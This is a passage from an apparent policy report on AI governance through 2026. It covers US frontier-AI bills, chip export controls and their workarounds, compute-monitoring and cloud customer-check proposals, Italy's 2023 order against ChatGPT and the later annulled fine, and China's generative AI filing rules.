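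Republican leaders John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, over a duty on developers to take reasonable care. The proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of that care and send government auditors to test models. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. Delay favours the developer when officials must act to block a model, whereas a licence requires the developer to wait for their approval.

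| Proposal | Power over a model | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No deployment without taking part in government tests | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency suspension by the Commerce Secretary | Trahan reworking it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency shutdown order | Not enacted; Lieu plans to pursue it |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Shutdown left to the company | Blocked from fast passage |
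| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Government tests, and perhaps a way to block release | No agreed text by late September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in September, not enacted |

The last bill in the table, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, goes further than any 2023 licensing proposal because it would permanently ban some systems. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research. Depending on how regulators interpret "ability", this criterion could cover models that companies already use to write their own research code.

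Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that the senators' negotiations had stalled. Cruz said a committee vote could come only after the November election. The Democrats then won both chambers. By 1 December Trahan was considering going ahead with a stricter FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would override only state laws weaker than its own rules and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

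Bills the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In the new Senate the Democrats will have 56 seats, four short of the 60 they normally need to end debate on a bill. Trump will still be president, and he has suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI companies. If every member votes, the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate to override his veto and 31 in the House, where Lau and colleagues count 259 Democratic seats.

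## Controlling chips and cloud access

A US president can already license exports but needs Congress to license training runs. In late August 2022 the US government told the chip designers Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed licences to send their best AI chips to China. A general rule followed on 7 October, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 researchers proposed using the same hardware to check what developers were training and who was renting the machines.

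### Why governments could reach the hardware

Chips have to be manufactured, sold and shipped, while anyone can email a dataset or an algorithm across a border. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing is easier to govern than the other ingredients of a model. Large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can keep chips from particular buyers. Computing can also be measured by counting operations.

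Very few companies made the chips. In 2023 Nvidia designed most of those used for training, and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan. A Dutch company, ASML, was the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC and ASML are outside the United States, but American export law also covers some foreign goods made with American technology, so the US government could restrict some chips that never entered the country.

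The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. Advanced chips qualify. *Export Controls* (2024), a summary from Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists medical diagnosis and modelling nuclear explosions among their uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules and can change them without a vote in Congress.

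### The limits of 2022 and the chips made to fit them

Under the rule of 7 October 2022, an exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip reached two limits. One concerned processing. BIS multiplied the trillions of operations a chip could perform each second by the number of bits in the numbers it worked on, and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100, the standard training chip at the time, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

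312 × 16 = 4,992

The other limit was 600 gigabytes a second for the connections between chips, which was exactly the A100's speed. This speed matters because developers split a large model across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. By default, BIS would refuse most license applications.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits. Nvidia therefore left the processors unchanged, cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the altered chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, after its engineers worked hard to get around the slower connections.

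BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping connection speed as a criterion. It kept the processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP), so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence, however slow its connections were. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) noted that press reports already expected further updates at least once a year.

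The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could have split one large chip into several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800, and let the customer connect them. For some less powerful chips, the exporter could notify BIS first and ship unless BIS objected.

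| Nvidia chip | Connections (gigabytes a second) | TPP | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No licence at first |

Nvidia then designed the H20 for the new limits. Its score was 32 points below the 2,400 threshold at which a chip of its density would have been subject to the notification procedure. The H20 is a poor chip for training, but its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often determines how quickly a finished model can answer. Fast memory became more valuable once reasoning models were using large amounts of computing to produce each answer. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the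 H20 also needed a licence, but in July it reversed course and said it would grant licences.

Within three years Nvidia had twice designed chips to fit the published limits. Numerical limits are fair to exporters, who know exactly what they may sell, but chip designers can also build to them. BIS took about a year to respond to the A800 and H800, and Chinese companies kept the chips they had bought in the meantime.

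### Denying chips to China and overseeing AI

BIS's stated aim in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is to restrict "China's ability to obtain critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities". In December 2024, BIS issued a package of rules that added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the package's purpose as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry.

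None of these rules limited what an American company could buy or train. A developer in California or London could order as many H100s as it could afford without testing any model for dangerous abilities. The largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year. The controls may have helped American developers a little, because Nvidia couldn't meet demand in 2023 and the chips it didn't sell in China went to other customers.

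The controls could still improve safety indirectly. If fewer companies can reach the frontier, governments have fewer to supervise, and a country with a comfortable lead can more easily be cautious. Haydn Belfield, whom Ansari quotes, described the chip rules as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". But under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that agreed to go without nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The chip rules offered China nothing in return and required no restraint from the United States.

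The chip controls also gave China a strong reason to make its own chips, which Washington will have little control over. The threat of cutting off supply works only while China has no other source of chips. China's progress was slow at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

### Shavit's proposal for monitoring training

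Hardware could have helped with most of the other measures of 2023. A pause, a licence and a reporting threshold all require officials to know roughly how much computing a developer has used, and usually only the developer knew. That has changed little. The United States, the EU and Britain all relied on developers' own figures, and Ansari found that none of the three had an independent technical way to check them.

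In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University proposed such a check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) He wanted inspectors to be able to detect a forbidden training run without seeing a company's model or data, and without monitoring consumer devices. His proposal has three parts:

1. **Records on the chip.** From time to time, the chip's built-in software takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. It stores a fingerprint of them, a short code that matches only those weights and does not reveal them.
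2. **Proof of what the developer trained.** The developer keeps a record of each run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector finds a fingerprint on a chip and asks which run it came from. To check the answer, a computer that both sides trust repeats short stretches of the training and confirms that they lead to the recorded weights.
3. **Tracking through the supply chain.** Governments register each chip when it leaves the factory and record every sale, so that nobody can quietly collect a large number of chips that inspectors don't know about.

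Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a country has N registered chips, a developer uses k of them for a forbidden run, and inspectors examine n at random. The chance that they miss every chip involved is approximately:

(1 − k/N)^n

If the run used 2,000 of 100,000 chips, inspecting 149 at random would leave about a 5% chance of missing it, since 0.98^149 ≈ 0.05. But sampling from the register can't detect the run if those 2,000 chips were never registered. Tracking chips is the least technical part of the scheme, but the inspections depend on it.

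With records from the chips, a reporting threshold would not have depended on the developer's honesty. Governments could have verified the six-month pause, at least for registered chips, and an international inspectorate would have had records to inspect. But the scheme could not have been ready for any of the measures adopted in 2023. Nvidia would have had to change its chips' software, and chips already in data centres might never have received a version that their owners couldn't tamper with.

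### What exists in 2026

Parts of the necessary hardware already exist. The H100 has counters that track operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips, but Nvidia added them to help engineers find faults, and a chip's owner can access them through its software. Ansari says a tamper-resistant meter still needs research and has no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take four more years to become common enough to be useful.

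The cost in silicon would be small. One design places 10,000 tiny security blocks on each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors in each, and each block can stop the chip when a paid-up or licensed allowance runs out. On an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, they would take up at most:

(10,000 × 40,000) / 80 billion = 0.5%

Protecting them from an owner with physical access to the chip is much harder. Ansari argues that regulators should ask for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than tamper-proof hardware. That seems right for a treaty, where a broken seal would be enough to justify demanding an explanation. It would do less against smugglers, since nobody inspects their chips.

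Shavit's second part, the proof of training, is among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's survey. A dishonest developer can try to invent a training record that leads to the same weights, and Shavit treated this as an unsolved research problem.

A cruder substitute is available when developers rent their chips. Cloud providers already have billing records. Software has also identified AI training from power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

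Chip tracking has advanced the most, because of smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make its location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence, mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, though nobody outside Nvidia has checked that number. Nvidia didn't say when the requirement would start or what would happen to a customer that refused.

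One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives half a millisecond after the server's request, the chip can't be more than 50 kilometres away. A dishonest owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Voltgrid News reported that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of these checks at about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it doesn't show who is using it.

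Nvidia's tool relies on signed reports that only its two newest generations of chips can produce, and a skilled attacker may be able to forge them. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks for advanced chips. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) opposed the bill as a blanket mandate for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

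Distrust between governments may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor that could track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did. If Chinese officials were asked to accept American monitoring hardware as part of a treaty, they would worry about features such as a location check designed to catch smuggling to China.

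### Asking cloud customers who they are

In 2023 the export rules barely affected developers that rented chips from cloud providers, because they imported nothing. That October, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for companies that rent out computing, modelled on the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. Providers would have had to establish who each customer was and what the computing was for, keep records, and report high-risk customers. The scheme would have applied only above a compute threshold that the government adjusted over time.

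The provider would identify the customer's real owners, its key staff and the purpose of the work. It would then count the hours of chip time the customer used, without looking at the customer's code or data, and issue a warning at set fractions of the threshold. At 40% of its theoretical speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes:

10^26 / (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

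A provider that set its warning at half the threshold would act after 35 million hours. If a customer split the work equally among three providers, none would see more than 24 million. Ansari calls this splitting the main difficulty with customer checks. The problem is limited because training a single model across several companies' data centres is slow and awkward. The simplest remedy is for providers to report to one government office that can add up the hours.

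Egan and Heim saw another advantage of cloud controls over controls on chip sales. A cloud provider can limit how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any moment, whereas a seller can't get a chip back once it has left the country.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed that same month, contained a similar but narrower clause. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The rules would also have required providers to make sure that foreign resellers checked their customers' identities. Egan and Heim had wanted to oversee frontier development generally, but the clause did not cover American customers.

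The department published its proposal on 29 January 2024 and had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. The proposal kept part of its legal basis, because an order from the end of Trump's first term had also called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The customer checks never took effect, so Ansari gives Biden's order too much credit in writing that it showed reporting by cloud providers to be feasible in practice.

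### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Nobody knows how many restricted chips reached China, because some smuggling may go undetected. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million, which authorities suspected might have gone on to other countries.

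The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide that the median is little more than a guess, but it suggests that the American case involved only a small part of the trade. BIS has to enforce controls on many kinds of goods with a budget that totaled about $191 million in 2024, less than a quarter of what the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost to buy.

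Chinese companies also had a legal alternative, which was to rent computing from data centres in other countries. The 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but BIS did not say clearly whether that covered such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of importers of advanced AI chips in the years that followed. Chips in those countries could serve Chinese customers without being smuggled.

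Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, and that the White House had said so earlier in the autumn. He also noted that Singapore accounted for almost 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 although no major AI developer is headquartered there. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it reflects where Nvidia sends its bills. Nvidia has reported that goods shipped to Singapore made up under 2% of its revenue in the 2025 fiscal year.

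### A worldwide system that BIS never enforced

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to deal with both problems through the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. Buyers in the United States and 18 allies faced no limit. BIS would normally refuse licences for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Each remaining country got a default allocation of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, which it could increase by making security commitments to the US government.

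The rule would also have required developers to get a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Like the White House commitments of 2023, the rule left developers free to publish their weights.

This rule was the closest the United States came to managing the growth of AI abroad, but it did little to oversee growth at home, where most of the largest training runs took place. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of its requirements. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

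In January 2026 BIS loosened the controls on China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that it would refuse export licenses for certain chips with a case-by-case review. Exports to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped within the United States, independent testers had to examine the chips, and the buyer had to screen its customers to prevent remote access by others. The change made it possible for Nvidia to sell China the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100.

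### The remote-access rule of November 2026

By late 2026 American policy was inconsistent. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy an H200, but it could apparently rent any number of them in Malaysia. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026) reported that the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to close that gap, but the bill did not become law. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) put the bureau's own version into force on 19 November and formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule.

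A seller now needs a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips those companies can use, at one site or across several linked sites. It doesn't translate the limit into a number of chips. National Law Review's calculation, using 15,832 for an H100, is:

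12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

With Nvidia's newer B300, 223 chips would be enough. The limit is very low. In Biden's 2023 order, a computing cluster became reportable at about 101,000 H100s, more than 130 times as many. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 add up to 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the new limit. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, which comes to:

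3 × 10^17 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations a year

A Chinese developer renting just under the limit could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about four months, but would need more than two years to match GPT-4's estimated training compute. Officials couldn't easily identify a cluster of that size by its electricity use, because it draws roughly a megawatt and BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely only at data centres above ten megawatts.

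BIS relies on customer checks instead, much like those Egan and Heim had proposed three years earlier. The seller must collect evidence that the data centre has screened its customers, including who ultimately owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this evidence, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explained that a data centre that later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence even for chips it already has. Fedasiuk thought compliance could be as simple as collecting basic customer information, but said everything would depend on enforcement.

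The controls are still meant to deny computing to particular countries. A data centre has to check whether its customer is Chinese, but not whether the customer is training something dangerous. A reckless developer from almost any other country could rent 100,000 chips without attracting BIS's attention, as long as it wasn't working on a model for a Chinese company.

National Law Review's lawyers noted that the rule doesn't cover Chinese companies renting chips inside the United States, because those chips have never been exported. The rule also exempts computing that a customer uses only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show. A data centre has to report the arrangement to BIS, but it has no reliable technical way to confirm that the customer isn't also training a language model on the same chips, a problem Shavit's records would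 have addressed.

BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the seller reports each month. Chinese chip designers will also find it harder to have their chips made abroad. BIS raised the possibility of import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

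The legal basis is less certain than that of the earlier chip rules. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS now also claims that its 2023 rule always covered a data centre whose main remote user was Chinese, and it has invited companies that broke the rule on that reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

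A court could reject the rule, and a later administration could abandon it as easily as this one abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia says it will apply the new requirements worldwide and supports legislation to give them a firm legal basis. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February to obtain a licence, and those that keep serving their Chinese customers without one may lose access to American chips.

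## Rules with immediate force: Italy's order against ChatGPT and China's interim measures

In 2023 Italy and China applied binding law to the finished product, whereas chip controls determine who can buy the hardware for training. Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT ten days after a data leak, and China had rules in force for public chatbots by 15 August, while legislators in Washington and Brussels were still debating theirs.

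### From a leak to an order in ten days

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, took up the matter after press reports about the leak.

The Garante acted under an existing law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and it lets national authorities limit or ban a company's use of personal data while they investigate. On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, used that power against OpenAI without waiting for his three fellow commissioners. An internal rule allows this in urgent cases, but such an order lapses unless the full panel ratifies it at its next meeting, within 30 days. The panel did so on 8 April.

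Stanzione gave four grounds, according to the translation in Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*:

- OpenAI had not told users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with their data.
- It had no suitable legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's answers about people were not always accurate.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms reserved the service for people aged 13 or over.

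Italy's order against ChatGPT took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply. Ignoring the order would have been a crime, and WilmerHale's *Italy’s Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023) put the possible fine at up to 4% of annual worldwide revenue.

Stanzione had barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy but had not told it to switch ChatGPT off. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users and, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, promised to cooperate. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, though he believed it was following all privacy laws.

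The block did not stop all the processing the order covered. OpenAI had already trained its models on text about Italians, and someone in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about someone in Milan. To comply fully, OpenAI would have had to remove Italians' data from its models, which nobody knew how to do reliably, or shut the service down everywhere. The Garante did not insist on either.

### Nine conditions and a restart

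OpenAI's managers met the commissioners by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante set out nine conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and promised to suspend its order once OpenAI had met the first seven:

| Deadline | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, for users and non-users |
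| 30 April | Let both groups object to its use of data about them that it had obtained from third parties |
| 30 April | Let both groups have false information about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible |
| 30 April | Show users the notice before they registered or returned |
| 30 April | Stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data |
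| 30 April | Let users object to training on their data, if it relied on legitimate interest |
| 30 April | Ask everyone in Italy for their age and turn away those who said they were minors |
| 15 May | Run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites |
| 31 May | Submit a plan for real age verification, to begin by 30 September |

The condition about contracts most directly affects how companies build models. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of a few legal grounds to use personal data. A contract justifies only what the company must do to provide the service, and OpenAI could answer a user's question without training its next model on that question. The Garante let OpenAI choose between asking for consent and relying on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require permission but does require the company to weigh its interest against people's rights.

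OpenAI reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. In response to the order, it had made changes that affected people well beyond Italy. It had given more information to users and non-users, including some outside Europe (ANSA, 2023). According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, it had also added a form that let all European users keep their chats out of training.

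OpenAI had not deleted or retrained a model. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) noted that it was still unclear whether the company had lawfully collected its old training data, or would delete someone's data from it on request. The age gate also relied on children to give their real age. So the Garante quickly secured changes to notices and forms, which a company can make in days, but left the harder question of training data to its continuing investigation.

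### Was the order proportionate?

Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. The lawyer Carlo Blengino, quoted by Benedetto (2023) on a mailing list, objected that Stanzione had cited extreme urgency to act alone without explaining what was so urgent. He added that ChatGPT had been public for four months and that the panel could meet within days.

Blengino's complaint about the reasoning is hard to answer from the text of the order, but the Garante could have made a stronger case for urgency. OpenAI was processing data about millions of people without a legal basis that the Garante could identify, and ChatGPT was generating false statements about some of them. Each day of service could produce more false statements, and a fine two years later wouldn't repair the reputations they damaged. A narrower order might have kept the service running and required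 notices and an age gate within two weeks, although OpenAI would then have had less reason to hurry.

In *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante* (Scudiero, 2023), the lawyer Lucio Scudiero objected to the demand for age checks because OpenAI would have to collect more personal data to carry them out. He also remarked that, a week after the open letter, Stanzione had in effect granted Elon Musk's request for a moratorium. The order resembled a moratorium only to a limited extent, since OpenAI stopped serving Italy but could go on training models for other countries.

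The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They estimated that Italians' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT block, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around censorship rose at the same time, so some people probably regained access to ChatGPT. These findings suggest that a national block causes brief disruption and is easy to evade.

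### A fine that the court annulled

The investigation took another year and a half. In *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It held that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 leak to it, trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, told people too little and not verified ages. According to the Garante, OpenAI had also failed to run the information campaign due in May 2023, yet ChatGPT had stayed online. The last conditions carried much less force once the service was running again.

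OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. That implies revenue of about €750,000. However, the GDPR's upper limits on fines depend on worldwide revenue, because otherwise a company could break the law in any small market and pay little.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's ordinary court, suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision because the wrong country's authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU deals with one lead authority on matters that affect several countries. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. The dates decided the case:

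- **26 January 2024.** The Garante formally opened proceedings to penalise OpenAI.
- **15 February 2024.** Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its base in the EU.
- **2 November 2024.** The Garante imposed the fine.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before 15 February, and said it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities coordinate their work. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. With the Garante's distinction, a court would have to settle the nature of each violation before it knew which authority could investigate it.

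PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports criticism by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who noted that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. A court usually has no reason to go further once it finds that an authority had no power to decide. Still, a company benefits under this result from setting up an office in the EU while a case against it is pending. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) called the fine, which no longer stands, the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind.

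The judgment did not annul the emergency order of March 2023, and the judge noted that the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. So an authority could probably still suspend a chatbot quickly, but it would have to leave the final penalty to the lead authority.

Whether companies may train on personal data from the web is a separate question, which regulators have been slow to address. Chiara (2025), a law-journal report on the fine, assessed the decision alongside the board's December 2024 opinion on AI models. That opinion accepted that legitimate interest could justify training, depending on a case-by-case assessment. According to the law firm Merits & Tree, the board did not publish guidelines on collecting web data for generative AI until July 2026, more than three years after Stanzione's order.

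On 30 March 2023, the day of Stanzione's order, the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US FTC to investigate OpenAI, according to WilmerHale. The agency's investigation became public in mid-July, when the press obtained its 20-page demand for records. In it, the agency asked about the March leak and about false statements concerning real people, which were also among the Garante's concerns.

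The FTC can't suspend a service by letter; it has to reach a settlement or prove its case. It is not known to have published any finding from this investigation. A successful case could have gone further than Italy did, because the FTC had previously made companies delete algorithms built with wrongly obtained data.

### What China demanded in April and settled for in July

On 11 April 2023, the day the Garante set its nine conditions, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules for generative AI. The CAC and six other central government bodies issued the final version, with "interim" in its title, on 10 July. Library of Congress' *China* (2023) lists the six, which include the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the ministries of education and of science and technology.

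AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces an English translation of the final text. In several places the regulators had replaced a guarantee with a duty to make an effort:

| Subject | April draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No exemption | Exempt if the developer does not serve the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Provider guarantees that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider takes effective steps to improve these qualities |
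| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective steps to make them more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden answers | Provider retrains the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Provider corrects the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' identity | Provider must verify it | No such duty here, though other laws require it for many online services |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,500 | No amount of its own; other laws apply |

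No developer could have met the April draft's standard for accuracy, because language models sometimes generate false statements however carefully developers select the training data. If the CAC had enforced the draft literally, it would have banned the technology. The economic and scientific ministries had an interest in avoiding that, which may explain much of the softening in the final measures. *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures* (Gong, 2023) says the final measures aim both to promote the technology and to ensure its security.

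The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China (Davis Wright Tremaine, *China Issues Generative AI Regulations*, 2023). They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the domestic public (clause quoted in Backer, 2023). A company could therefore train a foundation model of any size and use it internally, or sell access only abroad, without falling under the Measures.

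Dropping the small fine did not weaken the penalties, because regulators can punish a provider under China's cybersecurity, data-security and personal-information laws. The personal-information law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue. Where those laws don't cover a breach, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to fix the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

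### How a company files a model

A provider needs a security assessment and a filing if its service has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people. Officials interpret this broadly, so a general chatbot for the public normally needs both. According to the law firm Han Kun, China had already required both from March 2022 for recommendation algorithms that met the same test, and had extended the filing duty to AI-generated media in January 2023. The CAC could therefore build on its existing procedures and staff.

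The April draft required providers to complete the assessment before they served the public. The final text omits the word "before", but in practice companies wait for the filing. Baidu had shown its Ernie Bot to selected users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after officials had cleared it and several other companies' models. Although it is called a filing, the procedure works much like the licence to release a model that US senators were discussing at the time.

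The provider tests its own service and submits the results to the cyberspace office of its province or city, which checks them and passes the file to the CAC. A technical standard published in early 2024, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, gave the tests numbers:

- Reviewers check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- They put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.
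- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a set of ordinary questions, some of them about Chinese politics and history.

The last test prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. Under the 90% requirement, a service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. If a chatbot answers ten million questions a day, even one unacceptable answer in a thousand would mean 10,000 daily. The filing therefore can't guarantee that every answer will be acceptable, and providers also have to filter questions and answers after launch.

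An application that simply calls a model another company has filed needs only a lighter local registration. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 filed services and 435 registered applications by the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 more filings in January and February, and Digital Policy Alert's entry for March and April reports another 72:

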